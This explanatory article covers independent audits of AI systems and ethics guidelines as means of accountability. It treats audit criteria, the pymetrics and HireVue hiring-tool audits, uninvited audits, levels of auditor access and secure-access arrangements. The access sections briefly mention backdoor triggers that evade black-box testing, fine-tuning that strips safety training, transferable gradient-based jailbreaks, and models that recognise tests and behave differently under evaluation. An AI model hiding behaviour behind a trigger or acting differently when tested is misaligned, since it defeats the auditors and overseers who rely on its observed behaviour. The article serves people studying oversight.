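# Independent audits of AI systems and industry ethics guidelines as means of accountability

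## What an audit is and what accountability requires

An independent audit, also called a third-party audit, examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor is a person or body outside the organisation that builds or uses the system. Ethics guidelines are written statements of what AI systems and their makers should be like. Lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed both as ways to make organisations answer for what their systems do in tasks such as sorting job applicants, ranking search results or advising doctors. Audits and guidelines depend on each other because auditors need criteria to judge by, and guidelines that nobody checks rely on the goodwill of those who adopt them.

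### Kinds of audit

Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from older forms of auditing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and weighing it to establish how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. The auditee is the organisation being audited, and the audit criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with. The audit client is whoever asks for the audit, which may be the auditee itself, a customer or a regulator.

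Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), of the auditing firm BABL AI, hold in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that a requirement can serve as a criterion only if an auditor can observe or verify, from the available evidence, whether it is met. "The error rate for women may exceed the rate for men by at most two percentage points" qualifies, whether or not two points is the right figure, but "the system should be fair" does not.

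An audit provides assurance, the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives people who cannot check for themselves. How much assurance it provides depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. An auditor who accepts the company's own records can give some assurance against honest mistakes but very little against deception.

An organisation's own staff, or people acting on its behalf, conduct internal audits. These auditors can have close access to the code and data and can catch faults before release. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders find internal audits less credible, partly because organisations' methods vary so much and partly because organisations rarely share the results. ISO also recognises an intermediate type, the second-party audit, in which a customer audits a supplier, as a hospital might audit the vendor of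 its diagnostic software.

In a commissioned audit, the organisation being audited hires and pays an outside auditor. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party audits of algorithms today take this form. The paper therefore treats independence as a scale. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation paid by the auditee. At the top is an auditor who is appointed and paid by another party and has enforceable rights of access. Lam and colleagues would still consider an auditor paid by the auditee independent, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Financial audits normally work this way.

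Uninvited audits happen without the auditee's cooperation. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported racial bias in its scores. The 2018 *Gender Shades* study similarly examined commercial face-analysis products. Sources disagree about what counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues do not consider such work auditing in the conventional sense, since the investigators lack proper access to the system. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US government agency, uses the word only for independent evaluations, which excludes the internal audits that ISO includes. Because definitions differ, saying that someone has "audited" a system conveys very little.

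### Where algorithm audits come from

Uninvited audits descend from experiments on discrimination and have little to do with bookkeeping. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace them to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development set out to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Some studies send trained testers to ask for the same flat or loan. In others, researchers write two equivalent résumés, put a name such as "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on the other, send them to employers and compare the replies. Because chance decides which employer sees which name, a clear gap in the replies points to the name as the cause. Results from human testers are harder to interpret because two people always differ in more than race. The employers do not know they are taking part and have not consented, which would ordinarily count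 against a study. Scholars have accepted this because the evidence matters and is hard to get otherwise, and Urman et al. (2024) note that courts have found classic audit studies legal.

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method to study online platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system that travel agents could use to book flights on most airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, so they chose ranking rules that put American's flights there. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered that the ranking criteria be given to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose behaviour depends on users' data as much as on code. They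 compared five audit designs: reading the code, asking users what they see, downloading pages automatically, running fake accounts, and recruiting many real people to carry out set searches. They preferred recruiting real people, largely because, as they read American computer-crime law, researchers using automated methods risked prosecution. They also pointed out that the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of them important individually, whereas an audit of a search engine targets one powerful company, which can be expected to resist. According to Urman et al., platforms such as social media and search engines remain the most common subject of algorithm audits.

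### Benchmarks, impact assessments and certificates

AI companies also publish benchmark scores, impact assessments and certificates, all of which can easily be mistaken for audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a system is scored. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms a particular claim. By these definitions, running a benchmark is evaluation. A leaderboard doesn't show whether the company ran the test as described or whether the score is good enough for the purpose, so an auditor who uses a benchmark score as evidence must still establish both.

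In an impact assessment, assessors try to foresee whom a system could harm and how. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit by its output. The assessors, who are usually in-house, produce an open-ended list of risks ranked by priority, while an auditor has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. A certificate states that a product or organisation has met certain requirements. It may result from an audit (ISO lists certification audits among third-party audits), but the holder can show it without the evidence and reservations behind it. Goodman also distinguishes an audit from a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that a product meets specified requirements. An audit can be broader, since an auditor may also test a company's own claims about its system.

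### Accountability as a relation

The standard account of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a word for everything good in government. He proposed defining it more narrowly as a relation in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, a professional body or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

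Transparency does not meet this definition, because an organisation can publish documents that no particular forum ever examines. Consultation does not meet it either, because people have their say before a decision but nobody has to justify the decision afterwards. The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts bad publicity as well as fines, and requires only that a sanction be possible, not that anyone impose it. The forum also does not have to impose the sanction itself. Many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but must leave enforcement to a parliament, which can put pressure on the minister.

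Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and one part of the scheme is hard to apply to AI companies. The actor must feel obliged to give an account and must not be free to offer whatever account it likes, but Bovens allows the obligation to be self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. Whether a voluntary audit meets this condition then depends largely on what the company has committed to do. A firm that has publicly promised a yearly audit with published results has given up some freedom, and others will be able to see if it breaks the promise. It is hard to see what obligation remains if the firm chooses the questions and can withhold the results.

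An audit can supply only part of what accountability requires, as a company's annual accounts illustrate. The directors draw up the accounts. An auditor checks a sample of the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, so that investors, lenders and regulators can rely on the figures. If the auditor finds that the directors have overstated the year's sales, the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, but cannot dismiss the directors or repay anyone who bought shares because of the false figure. Further consequences depend on shareholders questioning the directors and voting them out, a bank calling in its loan, or a court punishing the fraud. If the shareholders are too scattered to act and the authorities are not interested, even a correct audit report may change nothing.

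Many people believe an audit guarantees things, such as the absence of fraud, that go beyond the auditor's task. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap." A company with accurate accounts may still be selling a dangerous product. The comparison with financial auditing also makes AI auditing look better than it is in one respect. Company law gives shareholders a meeting where they can hold managers to account, but people denied a job or a loan by software have no such forum and may not know that software was involved.

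### From criteria to consequence

Goodman describes accountability for AI as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation supports consequences such as liability or regulation. A single audit is easier to follow if the chain is divided into smaller steps. Someone sets the criteria the auditee must meet. The auditor obtains the necessary access, carries out or checks the tests, and states an opinion. That opinion is then published to people outside the auditee, and someone with power over the auditee acts on it.

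An auditor needs criteria for judging a system. Without them, the auditor cannot call any result a failure, and the auditee is free to call every result satisfactory. The auditor also needs access to more than public information. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of the leading AI companies lack such access, and that public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether the company withheld unfavourable findings.

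Auditors need not run tests themselves. Lam and colleagues defend "indirect verification", in which the auditee tests the system and the auditor examines how well it did so. This is cheaper on a large scale, and they argue that auditors who run their own tests are no longer independent enough to judge them. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The testing part of an audit fails when nobody has tested the system, or when the auditor cannot tell whether the tests took place as the paperwork describes. If there are tests but no auditor's opinion, readers have to interpret the measurements themselves, which does not help those who most needed the auditor's judgement.

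Most auditors of algorithms disclose neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, according to Lam and colleagues. The audited company then faces no outside pressure to change. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the audit, so they come to distrust the auditor instead of the company, and somebody else must then audit the auditor. Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, called this the "regress of mistrust". Still, a confidential report to a regulator with the power and the will to act may achieve more than a public report that nobody reads.

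Without a consequence, an audit is, in Bovens's terms, a non-committal provision of information. It may still be useful to customers or journalists, who can sometimes impose consequences of their own. A heavy fine does not make up for a weak criterion, since no one will be fined for breaking a criterion that every system meets.

### Guidelines, codes, standards and laws

Criteria come from several kinds of document, which differ in authorship and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

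| Document | Who writes it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guideline | An expert group, government, company or association, for anyone willing to adopt it | No legal penalty; perhaps criticism |
| Industry code | A trade or professional body, for its own sector | Discipline or expulsion, if the body has that power |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards organisation such as ISO | Refusal or loss of a certificate, and sometimes of a contract |
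| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with powers from one | Fines, court orders, compensation, a ban on sale |

The 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group belong in the top row, although they name auditability as a key part of accountability. Codes vary more than the table shows. Bovens describes professions whose codes bind every member and whose supervisory bodies enforce them through peer review; a doctor, for example, can be brought before a disciplinary tribunal. A trade association with voluntary members and no tribunal can do little more than ask its members to comply.

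A document's legal standing can also change while its wording stays the same. ISO's standards are voluntary, but a buyer can write one into a contract, and lawmakers can attach legal effects to compliance with a standard. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed rules, but some statutes call only for "appropriate" measures, and some voluntary standards set exact numerical requirements. Precision matters more to the auditor than binding force, because criteria can come from any row of the table once someone has broken the text down into conditions that can be checked against evidence. ISO even accepts the auditee's own policies as criteria, so a company with undemanding policies can honestly pass such an audit.

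## How an independent audit is carried out

A commissioned audit starts with a negotiation between the auditor and a company that has a reason to have a system examined, such as a legal duty, nervous customers or bad publicity. The two sides then sign a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, what it may see and publish, and who pays. Many audits never get this far. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Cathy O'Neil, founder of the auditing firm ORCAA, said she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear that if she finds a fault the company cannot fix, it can no longer plead ignorance.

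An audit's scope may be much narrower than the public later assumes. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the auditing firm ORCAA and announced in January 2021 that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had reviewed one hiring test for early-career candidates. It interviewed staff, customers and candidates but did not examine the code or training data. HireVue replied that ORCAA itself had asked to focus on a single use, and that the press release mentioned this limit.

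### Turning "fair" into criteria

The most detailed published procedure is the "criterion audit" of Lam and colleagues, whose firm sells such audits. In the first step, scoping, the auditor sends a questionnaire or interviews staff to learn what the system does and who uses it, then uses the answers to describe what will be audited. This step goes wrong if the system has several automated parts and the description leaves one out.

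The auditor then needs criteria. Lam and colleagues developed theirs for New York City's law on hiring software, which requires little more than impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a program selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

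The sum is easy, but the company has made several choices before anyone can do it. "Selected" could mean a high score, an interview or a job offer. Someone chose the pass mark and decided which applicants to count, and someone recorded or guessed their sex. Lam and colleagues therefore divide the demand into fourteen criteria, most with sub-criteria that specify the evidence. Eight concern the calculation. Among other things, the company must:

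- justify its definition of a positive outcome and any pass mark;
- list the settings customers can change, and say which ones affect who gets through;
- explain how it obtained the demographic data;
- report the uncertainty in each ratio, and test whether the gap between groups could be due to chance.

The last requirement matters because a gap in a small sample can easily be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one above less than one time in twenty. If each group had only 20 people, the same percentages would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

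Three more criteria concern governance. Someone must be accountable for the risk of bias, have defined duties and enough influence to change the product, and have carried out those duties before the audit began. The final three require a recent risk assessment that considers the people affected. Lam and colleagues include these because the calculation can miss what matters in practice. For example, if recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, an impact ratio that ignores page position measures the wrong thing. An auditor who finds this in the risk assessment should tell whoever is checking the numbers.

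These criteria are much easier to check than whether a tool is "fair", but they still leave room for judgement. Several require only that a choice be "appropriate". If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the company has to explain why the group is at a disadvantage, but no criterion sets a minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 could in principle pass. Lam and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the law, which does not require anyone to reduce the bias an audit finds. They also warn that the audit becomes a box-ticking exercise if the legal requirements are too restrictive.

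### Gathering and grading the evidence

For each criterion, the company submits documents such as policies, test results and committee charters. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews, and forms a preliminary opinion on whether the company has met the criterion. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, for example by inspecting communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The final opinion on each criterion depends on whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and whether it contains a misstatement serious enough to change the conclusion. For example, a charter shows that a company has set up a bias committee, but dated minutes recording the committee's decision to delay a release are better evidence that it does its job, and the auditor can compare them with the release records.

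The records an auditor needs often do not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who may be working on several projects at once, tend to regard documenting their data and tests as slow and optional. An auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to find out where a dataset came from or what anyone removed from it. Companies can also choose which records to show, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that this selective disclosure lets them manipulate the outcome. An auditor who watches an employee rerun a calculation can check the arithmetic, but cannot tell from this whether the company left inconvenient applicants out of the file. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, therefore advises auditors not to assume good faith and to examine data, code and models for signs of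 manipulation.

### Draft, opinion and follow-up

After reaching a verdict on every criterion, the auditor writes a draft report. Lam and colleagues let the company read it before publication, but only to point out factual errors or significant omissions. The company may point out that the data cover eleven months rather than twelve, for example, but may not ask the auditor to call a gap modest. Some auditors refuse to allow any review before publication. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because companies insisted on reviewing them before release.

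The published report lists which criteria the company met and gives an overall outcome and a formal opinion. It should also state what was in and out of scope and how much assurance the auditor offers. The company then receives a certificate. The usual problem is that readers do not know what a pass means. Financial auditors have four kinds of opinion with settled definitions, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. Lam and colleagues concede that AI auditors have no widely used equivalent.

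Their procedure ends when the certificate is issued. A follow-up would start from the failed criteria and end with evidence of repairs or a new test. Without one, a company can publish the report and change nothing. The same gap appears in the seven-stage model of auditing by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 auditing tools. The stages run from discovering possible harms to publicising the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) points out that none of them explicitly covers discussion between auditor and auditee or changes to the system.

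### The pymetrics audit

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes a commissioned audit whose contract and budget are also public. In 2020, Christo Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University examined pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with games. An employer's best performers in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, play twelve games adapted from psychology experiments. Pymetrics trains a statistical model to distinguish their play from other people's, then uses it to score applicants who play the same games. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who have given their sex and race. The company claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule.

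Pymetrics and the auditors agreed on the scope, and the auditors chose five questions within it. Did the code apply the rule correctly? Did the models use race or sex as inputs? Could manipulated data get a biased model past the test? Could a careless or malicious employee do so? Did pymetrics's data cleaning make the test misleading?

To answer the audit's questions, the auditors received internal documents, source code and eight of the files in which pymetrics staff build models. One file was blank and the other seven came from finished client projects, with full data included for one of them. The auditors did not tell pymetrics in advance what they would ask or test. At the end, they watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use. Because pymetrics picked the sample files, the auditors still had to assume that the material was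 representative.

The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors then posed as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated employee data. Each time, the software either caught the bias or produced a model that still met the rule. The software did not stop pymetrics' own data scientists from uploading an untested model, so the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable.

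The auditors did the most statistical work on the data-cleaning question. Players sometimes skip games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some demographic groups had more gaps than others, which could have distorted the test. They filled the gaps by other methods, tested a model again, and found that it still met the rule at the pass marks pymetrics normally used. They could not directly check whether the past players resembled real applicants, so they relied partly on a study by pymetrics. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the stated limits.

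Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 as a grant. Wilson and colleagues write that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on a good result. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the payments as "up-front", but the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* set three instalments, the last due within thirty days of the completion date. The agreement also gave pymetrics thirty days to read any planned publication and begin repairs, which the university would record in the text, but did not allow the company to edit the findings. Four pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, are co-authors of the 2021 article. The academics state that these co-authors did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

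Brookings judged this audit much more thorough than HireVue's, but noted that the auditors had not disclosed bias statistics for the finished models. The 2021 article does chart the ratio for one of them. The audit's narrow scope drew more criticism. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to examine combinations such as Black women. They also did not test whether the games identify good workers. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) observes that hiring audits are often framed this way, around the vendor's own public promises. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Ryan Carrier, head of ForHumanity, which runs a course for AI auditors, called such reports "a consulting gig" because they had no independent standards or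 certified auditors behind them.

Wilson and colleagues reply that the rule and the groups came from the regulators. They add that if pymetrics had chosen a less accurate model to protect combinations of groups the regulators did not recognise, it might have exposed itself to a legal challenge. As computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge the psychology behind the games. They also argue that they could reach a verdict only because pymetrics had already written down a claim that outsiders could test.

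This is a good defence of the audit as a check on that claim, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant, who may reasonably want to know whether the games measure anything relevant to the job. A lottery among many applicants would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too. The auditors listed the value of the games as an open question and urged pymetrics to publish its validation studies, which they had seen only in a confidential presentation.

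### Audits without the company's consent

Uninvited auditors can ask questions a company would prefer to leave out, but they have to work from outside the company. Often they must first establish that an organisation is using an AI system, which a hired auditor already knows.

One approach adapts the résumé experiments of the 1970s. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and asked a language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. Comparing the ratings by group was inconclusive because the result depended on which scores counted as success. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants, but less often received a 4 or 5. Even a clear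 gap might have reflected real differences in qualifications.

The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, changing only names, pronouns and similar signals. To check that the signals worked, they asked the models to identify each candidate's race and sex, and accuracy was usually above 90%. They had eight models of the time rate the altered applications. The models generally scored women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat above white ones. Differences in qualifications could not explain these gaps. For one model, the researchers also reworded the instructions, removed the interviews and swapped the district for a mostly white one in West Virginia, and the pattern persisted.

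These models are now old, and other studies of the period found bias in the opposite direction, so the results are weak evidence about current hiring software. The method also misses some kinds of bias, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge. A program that deletes names before scoring would pass perfectly, even if it marked people down for a club or a career break that is more common in one group. The researchers built the screening procedure themselves because, as far as they knew, the school district did not use one. To test an employer's real system this way, an outsider would normally have to send false applications.

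Other uninvited methods suit services that treat each user differently.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test inputs | Whether changing one detail changes the result | Misses bias that works through other details | Low if anyone can buy access; higher if it takes false applications |
| Automated test accounts | How a service treats different kinds of user over time | Scripts may not behave like people | False identities usually breach the terms of use |
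| Collecting public outputs | Patterns across thousands of listings or rankings | Cannot easily separate bias from other causes | May breach terms of use, copyright or computer-access law |
| Donated user data | What real people are shown | Volunteers may be unusual | Privacy law, especially if the data include other people |

None of these methods could have uncovered the missing upload check at pymetrics, for which the auditors had to see the company's internal process.

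### Legal protection for auditors

The US law that has worried researchers most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2016 Wilson, Christian Sandvig and others sued the government over the Act because they wanted to use fictitious accounts to study discrimination on hiring websites. In March 2020, the month Northeastern signed the pymetrics contract, a federal district court in Washington held that merely breaking a website's terms of use is not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search.

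These rulings make prosecution less likely, but a company can still sue researchers who study it for breach of contract, or close their accounts. In 2021 Facebook shut out New York University academics who were studying political advertising, saying it was protecting users' privacy. The academics, whose case is cited in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they were shown.

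The usual proposal is a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Many firms already make such a promise in computer security, agreeing not to sue researchers who report a flaw privately and allow time to fix it before publishing. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to make a similar commitment to people who test their models in good faith, covering both lawsuits and account suspensions. A weakness of a voluntary promise is that the company may also decide who is acting in good faith, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers instead. However, a company that expects embarrassing results has little reason to sign up, and only legislation could bind it.

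## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even an auditor with a signed contract sees only what the company agrees to show. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found that outside evaluators of commercial AI models usually get access much like a customer's. They send requests to the company's servers and read the responses, which is called black-box access. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's internal values, such as weights and activations, and grey-box access lies in between. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, to information about how the company built and runs the system.

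### Levels of access

Each level of access lets the auditor check claims that would otherwise have to be taken on trust.

| What the auditor sees | A claim the auditor can now check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | "The tool selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men" | Why the system gave each answer |
| Output probabilities | "Answers the model rates 70% likely are right about 70% of the time" | How the model arrived at the probabilities |
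| Activations and weights | "Safety training removed the dangerous knowledge and did not just teach the model to refuse" | What the company knew and intended |
| Training data | "The exam questions in our published scores were not in the training data" | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents, logs and staff | "We held back the release until the safety team approved it" | Whatever staff never recorded and will not disclose |

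An auditor can learn a good deal from outputs alone if the company supplies the right version of the model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters as well. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a bank's computers, the auditor cannot tell whether it is able to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes "helpful-only" models, which lack the training to refuse, among the things a black-box auditor might receive. Testing such a model shows what a criminal could obtain if the safeguards failed.

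An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities doesn't have to ask the same question many times. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability before picking one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" is dangerous advice. An auditor who sees only the answers and asks 100 times will usually get between 21 and 39 yeses, which gives only a rough estimate of that chance. With the probabilities, the auditor can read off 30% after asking once.

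Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while handling a particular input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Questioning the model can only show that it didn't do so in the cases tested. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. An auditor may also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples, which showed that the dangerous abilities were still there.

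Training data help an auditor interpret what a model can do. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, which Bucknall and colleagues note is less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings. But the data cannot show how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that developers can train models that differ in accuracy and fairness on the same data. They say much the same about knowing the training procedure, though it can expose a questionable choice. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the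 weights could have asked Facebook much earlier to justify them.

To check claims about a company's conduct, auditors need access to documents and people. Brundage and colleagues want them to see decision logs, meeting notes and incident reports, and to interview staff. They also want "compute accounting", a record of what the company used its processors for, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that without operational records, auditors cannot test whether a company's controls work in practice.

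Access is also of little use without enough time. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week. In that time, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tests and have little chance to repeat one that went wrong.

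### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a request contains a certain phrase, an auditor who does not know the phrase could question the model for months without detecting the misbehavior. With a limited number of queries, auditors can prove that a fault exists, but they cannot prove that there is none without further assumptions.

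White-box access makes the search more systematic. The auditor can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, and software can use them to improve an attack step by step. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models whose weights anyone can download, then found that the attacks also worked on these closed models. Many of the attacks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

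Casper and colleagues also fear that a weak audit gives the public false confidence. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They admit that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect, and that thorough analyses had covered only simple tasks. Their case for letting auditors attack and fine-tune the model is stronger, because a successful attack is a finding even if no one can explain it.

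Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and more only when the question requires it. Outputs are evidence about the particular system people will use. A test that needs only inputs and outputs also works on competing products, and still works after a developer redesigns the model. They acknowledge that such tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which courts often consider. Their position is therefore closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the public needs close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot tailor a large-scale procedure to every system.

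Cen and Alur also claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company sells the same system it submits for testing, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing a model's behaviour cannot confirm this. A company may be tempted to switch versions, because the model that does best in an audit may not be the one customers like most. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed cars to weaken their emission controls outside official tests. They suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. A dishonest company could attach the wrong identifier, so auditors would eventually need cryptographic proof as well. Models that recognise tests could cause the same mismatch even if the company is honest.

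### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse deeper access. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars by early 2025, and anyone who copied the weights would have much of the product. Partial access can leak secrets too, since researchers have used output probabilities to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, which may pose a greater risk.

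The security objection is that thieves could use stolen weights without safeguards, and that a detailed description of a filter helps people evade it. Training data may also contain personal information that privacy law forbids the company to share. Companies can also have less respectable motives for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data makes it harder to sue a developer for copyright infringement.

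The law often supports companies that limit what auditors can see. According to Cen and Alur, the risk assessment rules in California's privacy statute do not require a business to divulge trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

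Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public.

Evaluators need secrecy too. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model. When the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used only a "semi-private" set of questions, because these had to pass through OpenAI's servers. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs information that the other wants to protect. A developer may also have good reasons to watch the evaluator. After reading a report by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more if it had known the details of METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues think developers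 could provide most of that help by giving evaluators more information about the model instead, which would leave the evaluators more independent.

### Arrangements for secure access

The simplest way to protect confidential information is to have the auditor work at the company's offices, on its equipment, under a non-disclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues note that company mergers use "clean teams", who study confidential information but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

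In a remote audit, the company can run the auditor's program on its own servers and return the results, so the model's weights never leave the company. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data. But the company must read and approve the code, so it sees the test in advance.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot inspect or alter. The company's model runs on the auditor's questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out. The hardware can also certify which model it ran and under what conditions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls this an attestable audit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have taken part in trials, but as of January 2026 these covered only small systems that were not in commercial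 use, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes running a whole large model in an enclave as impractical, because enclaves have limited memory and slow the work down.

Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. In the system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the company publishes hashes of its training data and weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The company proves that it trained this model on this data. The auditor then requests a calculation, such as a count of copyrighted images, and receives the answer with a proof that the company ran it on the same files. The auditor learns the model's architecture but nothing else about the data or weights. The proof does not protect against tampering with the data before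 training. For language models with tens of billions of parameters, producing these proofs still took too much computation in 2026. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for occasional audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

A few developers partly solve the access problem by publishing their weights, which anyone can download and run white-box tests on. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds companies becoming more secretive overall, but names Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as partial exceptions. Where a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, by holding the refusal against the company in their conclusions.

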